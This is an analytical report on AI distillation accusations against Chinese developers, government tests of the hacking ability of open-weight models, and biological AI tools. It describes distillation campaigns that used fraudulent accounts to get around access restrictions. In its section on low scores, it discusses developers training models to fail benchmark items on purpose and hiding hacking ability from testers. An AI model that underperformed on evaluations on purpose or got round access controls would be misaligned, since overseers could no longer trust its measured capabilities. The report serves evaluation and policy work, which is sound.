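The first major accusation came on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. Nolan (2025) reported it in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, citing David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. OpenAI said it had seen some evidence of distillation but published none. Press reports that week said Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people with suspected links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. If so, the traffic appeared one to four months before R1's release, but the public learned of it only afterwards.

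DeepSeek's researchers later told reviewers at the journal Nature that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but they acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI models. Outsiders had little chance of verifying the denial. Analysts can look for one model's language patterns in another's output, as the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* explains, but a model trained on enough ChatGPT text from the web might show the same patterns.

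In February 2026, three American developers made new accusations of copying. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google cited a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic gave the most detailed account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), blaming three Chinese companies for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

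| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading other models' answers; rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with tools; coding; operating a computer; vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Multi-step coding tasks; using and coordinating tools |

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions. It compared internet addresses and technical details of the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic published these conclusions without the underlying records, so readers can't check them.

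On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, alongside the allegation about GB300 chips. CyberScoop noted that he didn't explain how the government knew. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said the same day that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had also copied GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

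Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him joking, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." China's Commerce Ministry also cited the short interval, and said that the accusations lacked any evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

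The interval may have been longer than Xian said, since the release dates behind Raschka's lag estimates put Fable 5's launch on 9 June, five weeks before K3. But even two weeks is enough for a late stage of training. If a developer collected 13 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, it would have 26 billion tokens. At the speed DeepSeek reported for V3, one training pass over them would take about 4,900 chip-hours, or five hours on 1,000 chips. K3 is larger, but training would still take days at most once the developer had the data. Xian's reply is therefore a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable's outputs, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot used them in a late stage of training.

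The American government published its fullest account on 8 September 2026, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They repeated the claim about Fable 5 and K3, again without publishing evidence.

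Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 after their first release, which could explain some of the later models on the list, but not those two. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include a version of gpt-oss, whose licence doesn't forbid training on its outputs. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason to be careful with the details.

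China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

### API traffic as a warning

The MiniMax campaign is the best evidence that API traffic can give early warning. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic could see that a rival was training a model, and on which skills. But Anthropic gave no dates for the campaign, so outsiders can't calculate the lead time, and the public learned of the campaign only in February 2026.

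Detection usually depends on patterns across many requests. One request for careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of near-identical requests from coordinated accounts are suspicious. One early system, PRADA, raised an alarm when the distribution of a customer's successive queries differed from normal use. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for attempts to collect a model's reasoning and for accounts that act together.

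Checking accounts one by one would produce too many false alarms. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 21,600 distillers and 100,000 innocent customers, so more than four in five alarms would be false. If the detector wrongly flagged only one innocent customer in 10,000, about 96% of its alarms would be correct. Evidence that accounts are coordinated can help a detector reach that accuracy, but large companies and research projects also send many similar requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, warns that every common distillation method also has benign uses.

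Identifying the company behind the accounts is even harder, particularly when requests pass through intermediaries. The providers who make these judgements also have a stake in them. Anthropic used its disclosure to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported, and any American developer benefits if customers think a cheaper rival copied its work. These interests don't make the findings false, and Brockman passed up an easy chance to accuse Moonshot, which suggests that providers don't always claim the most they can. But a government that relies on such findings should ask to see the records.

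A lack of suspicious traffic is also weak evidence that capabilities aren't spreading. A developer that runs an open-weight teacher model on its own servers sends no requests to any provider, and one that makes its own discoveries doesn't need a teacher. Traffic also doesn't show whether training on a model's outputs worked.

Publications can partly make up for the providers' secrecy. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found military researchers using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for distillation. Anyone can check these sources, but they include only what researchers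 were willing to publish. Watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a provider hides in its model's text, might one day let a provider show that a finished model had trained on that text. This would be better evidence than publications, but it would come only after the model's release.

### How much distillation explains

American officials attribute most of China's progress to distillation. The agencies behind the September advisory call it the "critical core" of the six companies' development. CNAS (2026) makes the weaker claim that it helps China remain an "even faster follower". Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

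Small amounts of data can matter late in training, so the volume of data doesn't show how much these exchanges helped. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would come to 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of the amount it used to train V3. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to less than 0.2% of that amount. Yet reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions was enough to improve DeepSeek's small mathematics model. Anthropic could also count only the exchanges it detected on its own service.

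Delays after copying gets harder are better evidence of how much developers rely on it. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed that date partly because of stronger safeguards against distillation, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same source said that new American limits on computing could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. These accounts suggest that distillation and chips both matter, and that chips may matter more. However, the sources are anonymous, and a company that misses a release date has a reason to blame the US government.

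Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. The company built it on an existing 750-billion-parameter model and says a new design makes it perform like models three or four times that size. If that is right, Zhipu can make progress without a new teacher model, though it may also have used distilled data.

Kratsios predicted in an April 2026 memo that companies that depend on distillation will have trouble keeping up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, Chinese models should fall further behind American ones in 2027. But the chip rule of 19 November 2026 could have the same effect. Developers with enough chips inside China would be the most informative to watch, because the rule affects them less.

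The dispute also matters for the adaptation buffer. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't use, so if followers depend heavily on distillation, keeping a dangerous model private delays them as well as protecting the model from direct misuse. If distillation is a minor input, they will reach the same capability almost as quickly without access to the model.

### Weak where the teacher refuses?

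A model trained mainly on another model's answers should be weakest on subjects where the other model refuses to answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* applies this idea to hacking. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a dataset collected from Claude would contain few good examples. Kimi K3 fits the pattern: it is close to the leading models on general benchmarks but scored less than half as much on a test of exploiting software flaws. The British and American government institutes that ran the test had switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models could use skills that anyone collecting their outputs would rarely have seen.

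The pattern has other explanations. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes critics who accuse Chinese developers of training models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would also make a model look worse on an unfamiliar test. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking skills, or had too little compute to train its model on long, difficult attacks. Chinese models have also trailed American ones in hacking since at least early 2025, long before Fable existed, although their developers may have distilled earlier Claude models.

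Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing K3 with an open model that never trained on Claude. Suppose K3 trailed the leaders by 10 points on ordinary coding, which Claude's filters allow, and by 40 on writing exploits, which they block. If the other model trailed by 10 on coding and 35 on exploits, most of K3's extra weakness on exploits would come from something that affects both models, and Claude's refusals would explain only about five points. Without such a comparison, K3's results are compatible with distillation but weak evidence of it.

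The weakness may not last, whatever its cause. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a student model can acquire strong coding skills but little of the teacher model's safety training. Those skills are also useful for hacking, and a developer can build on them with reinforcement learning without sending the teacher model any forbidden requests.

### Sharing findings between companies and governments

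A provider that sees only its own traffic may miss a campaign that involves several companies. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, already had an agreement that let member companies exchange warnings only with each other. The agreement covers flaws in models and ways around their safeguards, among other things, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Anthropic says it also sends technical indicators to cloud providers and authorities.

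Under Kratsios's April memo, the White House also planned to tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In September the three security agencies urged model providers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to compare what they see. Pooling records could reveal campaigns that no single company would notice, but it could also spread mistakes. If one company names the wrong culprit and others repeat the claim, their agreement looks like independent confirmation.

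In Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators, who defended it as a standard technique. The regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

All these arrangements aim mainly to stop copying. Software vendors, hospitals and power companies would benefit from a different kind of notice, about which dangerous skill someone is trying to copy and when the copying began. Providers could send this notice without naming the suspected company, which would avoid the hardest part of attribution.

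## Hacking ability in open-weight models in 2026

Traffic records can reveal an attempt to copy a skill, but finding out whether it succeeded requires testing the finished model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, test the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models.

AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that some of the largest jumps so far came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the Cyber ECI, the hacking version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and Mythos Preview scored 165 in April. By late October the best closed models had gained only six more points.

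Both April models were closed. Defenders wanted to know when anyone would be able to download an equally capable model, and they could use AISI's tests to estimate this.

### Narrow tasks and a simulated network

AISI's narrow tasks each test one skill, such as finding flaws in software or breaking weak encryption. AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. A technical person without security training could typically solve 18. Another 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience in security, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. A model gets five attempts at each task and can use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

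"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out a 32-step attack by itself, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each and counts the steps it completes. Nobody defends the network, there is no penalty for setting off alerts, and the designers deliberately left a way through. A model that finishes could probably attack a small, weakly protected network, but the test doesn't show how it would do against a well-defended one.

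In July 2026 AISI published results for two open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

| Open-weight model | Level on narrow tasks | Level on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

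AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not the best of its time, so it lagged by more than seven months there. The evidence that the gap has narrowed is also thin, because it comes from two models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 at all four skill levels, but the expert level had only eight tasks, so consistently solving one more would raise a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

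AISI also warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jumps. GLM-5.2 shows how quickly an open-weight developer matched the February frontier, but no open-weight model had yet matched the April models, so the measured lag does not show how long that would take.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in each comparison always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

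Low prices can partly make up for low ability. Someone could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. If each run independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 71 runs would be 76%. Repetition helps less if a model keeps getting stuck at the same point, and on a real network each failure gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

### CAISI on GLM-5.2

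CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. The assessment rates GLM-5.2's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released six months before it, in December 2025. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite, with open-weight models about four months behind in general ability in early 2026 and six to seven months behind in hacking in October. The two hacking figures aren't directly comparable, because CAISI's is for GLM-5.2 on the day of its release, while Epoch AI's is for a later model some time after its release, when the April jump had moved the frontier. So it is unclear whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in other skills.

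CAISI used two public hacking tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful exploit (a working attack) it can. It earns credit for up to 16 signs of progress, the most serious being full control of the target. CTF Archive consists of difficult security puzzles.

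| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF Archive | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, despite a lag of only four months, because frontier models had improved so much in April. The two April models also rank in opposite order on the two tests, so an open-weight model could match one of them on puzzles long before it matched the other on exploits.

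GLM-5.2 had a better public reputation than the tests justified. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported in June that the model had "rocked the internet" by matching systems like Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out by itself. Zhipu claimed that it was better at coding than Opus 4.7, though not as good as Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test that CAISI had built and kept free of contamination.

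CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, so Zhipu couldn't change the model during the test. It also reproduced two of Zhipu's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. These steps take time, and according to CAISI (2026), it finished on 8 July and published on 17 July, a month after the weights came out. Defenders could learn from the report what attackers already had, but they couldn't use it to prepare before the release.

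### The joint test of Kimi K3

The assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 came sooner. Moonshot opened access on its own servers on 16 July 2026, and the two institutes published joint results on 23 July, four days before anyone could download the weights. Four days is too short to fix much, but the case shows that hosting a model before releasing its weights can give testers time to warn people.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and well behind the best American models. The Decoder reports ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. ExploitBench gives partial credit, so K3's score doesn't mean it completed a third of the attacks. K3 gained full control of a target in none of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average.

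On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

The 44-point gap on ExploitBench overstates how far K3 was from the April models. Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models were unnamed, and that their average was 19 points above the score CAISI had given Mythos Preview earlier that month. K3 trailed Mythos Preview by about 25 points and GPT-5.5 by 8 or 9. These comparisons are rough, since GLM-5.2's score differs by three points between the two reports.

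The institutes call the results preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so its overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores draw on several tests. The American models were tested with their safeguards off, so the public would have got less help from them than the scores suggest.

### When would an open-weight model match Mythos Preview?

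If AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months holds, open-weight models would gain the hacking abilities that appeared in April between August and November 2026. AISI's older lag of 6 to 10 months would put this between October 2026 and February 2027.

In April, only people inside AISI could have made the later forecast, and no one could have made the earlier one. AISI published both lags in July. Outsiders had rougher estimates. In June, for example, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that America led China by six to nine months, which would have pointed to October at the earliest.

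Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, is the strongest candidate for matching Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated, complete exploits by itself. GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside the company's control. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as near Mythos Preview's level, which is a weaker claim than saying the two are equal.

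Whether any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by early December depends on the test.

| Standard for a match | Mythos Preview | Open-weight model | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing The Last Ones at least once | First model to do it, by April | Kimi K3, July | Yes |
| Completing The Last Ones as often | 6 of 10 runs (newer version) | Kimi K3, 1 of 10 runs, July | No |
| ExploitBench score | 57.2% | Kimi K3, 32.2%, July | No |
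| Building complete exploits by itself | April | GLM-5.3, September | Yes, in kind |
| Cyber ECI | 165 | GLM-5.3, 160, October | Not quite |

The first row is the weakest evidence. A model that completes the network attack 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten runs, so K3 might easily have recorded no successes. Ten runs are also too few to separate some models. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in three of ten runs, but if the two models were equally good, GPT-5.5 would still beat K3 by at least as much as it did nearly 30% of the time. The average number of steps is more informative, and K3 was far behind the leaders on that measure.

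The target also changed, because Anthropic improved Mythos Preview without releasing a new model. AISI's figure of six completions in ten comes from a newer version than the one it first tested. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs. No model had solved that network before. Forecasters should therefore specify which version of Mythos Preview they mean.

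GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview and two below GPT-5.5 on the Cyber ECI, an index that combines several tests. Epoch AI warns that some scores come from only a few tests, so the two-point gap may be noise. The comparison also doesn't show the gap in December, because it predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, and GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released on 23 November.

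The evidence suggests that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, came close to Mythos Preview's score in September but did not reach it. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, so Zhipu had released the model by then, at most 163 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Barry's figure of six to seven months is longer mainly because it counts up to October. Counting to GLM-5.3's release instead would shorten the lag by at least a month.

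If an open-weight model only had to come close to Mythos Preview, the 4-to-7-month forecast was right and the 6-to-10-month forecast was at least two weeks too late. If it had to complete The Last Ones once, K3 did so 100 days after Mythos Preview was announced, earlier than either forecast predicted. If it had to equal Mythos Preview's score on the Cyber ECI, none had done so by late October, when the 6-to-10-month forecast still had months left.

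The lag is therefore useful for planning but a poor way to predict a date. Open-weight developers did not take a year to catch up after a large jump at the frontier, though AISI was right to caveat that they might. But one correct forecast is weak evidence, especially since a four-month window covers a third of a year. A forecaster who picked such a window at random from the following twelve months would also have had a fair chance of being right.

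The forecast also came late. AISI published the shorter lag estimate after Moonshot had announced K3 on 16 July, so it gave at most about two months' notice of GLM-5.3, less than the 90 days software vendors usually get to fix a reported flaw. Defenders who relied on the older estimate in April would have expected to have until October. They would have done better to plan for the shortest plausible lag, because being ready a month early does less harm than being ready a month late.

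Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing started work without needing a forecast. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. That figure does not show how many were fixed.

### After the release of GLM-5.3

If open-weight models reached roughly Mythos Preview's level in September, signs of harm might have followed. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits earlier predictions. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos Preview. In early autumn, Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold "by all measures" and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release.

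A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, and some people called it Black October. Lambert still largely thinks the world would have coped with an open-weight Mythos in April, but he is less comfortable with his original word, "fine". He now expects an expensive period in which the software industry has to change how it works.

The number of disclosed flaws is a poor indicator of what attackers can do. Disclosures usually come from people reporting flaws to get them fixed, so the count rises when defenders get better tools, whether open or closed. Break-ins would be better evidence, but victims often keep them quiet and seldom know whether the attacker used AI.

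Controlled demonstrations avoid that problem. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, which cost about $1,000 each, worked for six releases of the browser. This shows that a downloadable model could do the technical work, but not that criminals were using one to do it. As Lambert points out, a working exploit is only one part of an attack.

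### Training data that Moonshot left out

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed hacking data from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises while trying to keep general coding skills.

The evidence comes from an unpublished test that Moonshot ran itself, in which models find and exploit flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The filtered model failed twice as often (19% versus 9.5%), which is a real reduction in ability if the test is sound, but it still succeeded about four times in five. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than K3.

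One reason may be that Moonshot started from K3. On the Kimi website, it describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the stage after the initial training on text. Unless Moonshot repeated the initial training, the filter could affect only what the model learned later. K3 had already learned enough to complete The Last Ones once, and its weights have been public since July.

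Moonshot says it does not want to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Taken literally, this would still allow it to publish a model much better at hacking than any previous open-weight model, as long as closed models stay ahead. Defenders care about what people can download, so the frontier among open-weight models matters more to them.

The company also had reasons to advertise its restraint. About a week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Publishing the test and the unfiltered score for each type of task would let outsiders judge how much difference the filter made. Publishing the unfiltered model would let them check this directly, but it would also release the abilities the filter was meant to withhold.

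Filtering also makes it harder to forecast a model's hacking ability from its general ability. The two have mostly risen together, so forecasters treat a high score on a general index as a sign of strong hacking ability. K3.1 Pro is meant to be an exception. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of work in a computer terminal, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%, but anyone who estimated its hacking ability from that score would probably guess too high.

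The lag would grow if every leading open-weight developer filtered its data, but it may hardly change if only one does. The lag depends on whichever open-weight model is best at hacking, which in September was Zhipu's. Moonshot's filter lengthens the lag only if an unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have been better at hacking than Zhipu's model.

### What a low score can mean

A monitor who sees a low hacking score has to decide whether the model lacks the ability, whether someone has suppressed it, or whether the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out, because each leads to a different forecast. A model that lacks the ability will probably stay weak until somebody spends a lot on training it. Suppressed ability can come back quickly once the weights are public, because anyone can train them further. If the testers didn't try hard enough, attackers may already have the ability.

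Weak testing can easily change a result by more than the lag itself. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.3-Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. In the same study, that length had doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, so the bigger budget was worth

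5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months

of progress. The study put the lag of an earlier open-weight model, GLM-5, at 5.7 months. If testers gave a closed model the larger budget and an open one the smaller, they could nearly triple the apparent lag. Some of the gain may have come from having a second try, since the researchers reran only the failures.

AISI guarded against this by repeating its narrow tasks with 50 million tokens each, 20 times the original budget. The open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. But AISI did no special work to get the best out of the open-weight models, and says its results probably underestimate them slightly. Small details can affect scores. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Zhipu had supplied.

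If a model's score is still climbing when its tokens run out, a larger budget would probably raise the score. But GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until about step 11 and then stalled, so more tokens alone might not have helped much. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sticking to a long plan. The distinction matters for forecasting because a developer can improve long-term planning with ordinary office and coding tasks unrelated to hacking.

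Suppressed hacking ability is harder to spot. Refusals are one visible sign, and AISI saw a few from V4-Pro, mostly on tasks that involved working out how a program functions, but they hardly affected its results. A model with filtered training data does worse without having to refuse anything. It may look unusually weak at hacking for a model so good at coding, as K3.1 Pro would if Moonshot's filter works. But uneven skills can also have innocent causes, such as the developer's choice of which tasks to train the model on.

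A better check is to give a copy of the model a little extra training on security exercises and see how fast it improves. A large gain from little training would suggest the skill was mostly there already. Government testers can do this with any open-weight model, without publishing the retrained model. They should report the score after the extra training alongside the original score, because an attacker with the weights can also retrain the model.

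Developers could also hide an ability from a particular test, for example by training a model to fail at problems it recognises from a public benchmark. The published results contain no sign that Zhipu, DeepSeek or Moonshot did this, and a developer selling a coding model has good commercial reasons not to. But it would be easy to do with ExploitBench, which is public, and harder with simulated networks that the testers change from time to time.

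### A harder test for 2027

The best closed models have improved since April. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described its hardest simulated network so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a way through. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, both solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

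GPT-6 Astra was on Epoch AI's index by 23 October. With AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match it between February and May 2027, or somewhat earlier, since OpenAI may have released GPT-6 Astra well before 23 October. The 6-to-10-month lag would put the date at April to August 2027. Limits on Chinese developers' computing could delay such a model, as could China's draft export controls if the final version covers model weights.

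This forecast will be easier to score than the one for Mythos Preview if people fix the conditions in advance. A reasonable rule would be that an open-weight model has caught up if it solves Zero Energy in at least five of ten runs in AISI's tests, and that the date it caught up is the date its weights were published. AISI would have to keep the network unchanged and give every model the same token budget.

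## Biological AI: capability that needs little computing power

Chatbots like GLM-5.2 can advise people on laboratory work as well as on hacking. Biologists also use a second kind of AI, which works directly on DNA, proteins and other biological data. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues call these systems AI-enabled biological tools and describe them as narrow but highly capable. A tool might predict a protein's shape, for example, or propose a protein that doesn't exist in nature.

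Some specialised biological tools could help experts do things nobody has done before, and GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that this might make deadlier attacks possible. A separate concern is that a chatbot could help a novice do what experts can already do.

### Tools that a university can train

Chip and data-centre trackers mostly miss specialised biological tools because training them takes so little computing power. An American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. By the formula used for xAI, a run of that size takes about 70,000 H100-hours. A university could finish it in about six weeks on 64 rented chips for roughly $140,000. The chips would need about 100 kilowatts,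 compared with the 150 megawatts available at xAI's first Memphis site.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that many biological AI tools need only modest computing power and open datasets, so hardware restrictions often don't affect them. Lowering the compute threshold further would cover a lot of harmless research. It might also miss the dangerous tools, since how well compute predicts a biological model's risk is still an open question, according to GovAI.

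Academic groups often publish what they build. For example, the University of Washington released its protein-design tool RFdiffusion3 as open source, according to the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a regular review by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. When a group publishes a paper and a working tool together, the capability starts to spread at the same time as the first public signal appears, which leaves no lead time.

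These tools used to require some programming and biological training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that chatbot-based agents can now do some design work with them autonomously, which opens the tools to more people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, who expects agents to run whole sets of narrow tools and explain the results in plain language. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) also focuses on tools that agents can use. An old tool can therefore become more dangerous without being changed, and tracking only new releases would miss this.

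### The Global Risk Index

In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. The researchers found 890 tools in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches, a total of 1,131 from 76 countries. They narrowed these to 367 that might be at the frontier, then chose 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and abilities relevant to misuse. The tools fall into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. The researchers gave each of the 57 a composite score based on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability.

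RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools Red, the highest level of concern, and 15 Amber. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Zakaria reports that over 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight, were open source. Those eight had already spread when the Index rated them. The 23% share of Red tools applies only to these advanced tools and is weak evidence about the other thousand.

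The Index was also likely to go out of date quickly, because more than half of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. If new tools keep replacing old ones at that rate, an 18-month-old edition will omit about half of the frontier tools.

Waiting for journals adds more delay. In one project, researchers used AI to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* dates the project to August 2026, when the journal Science published the study, but Zakaria had already presented the result in January.

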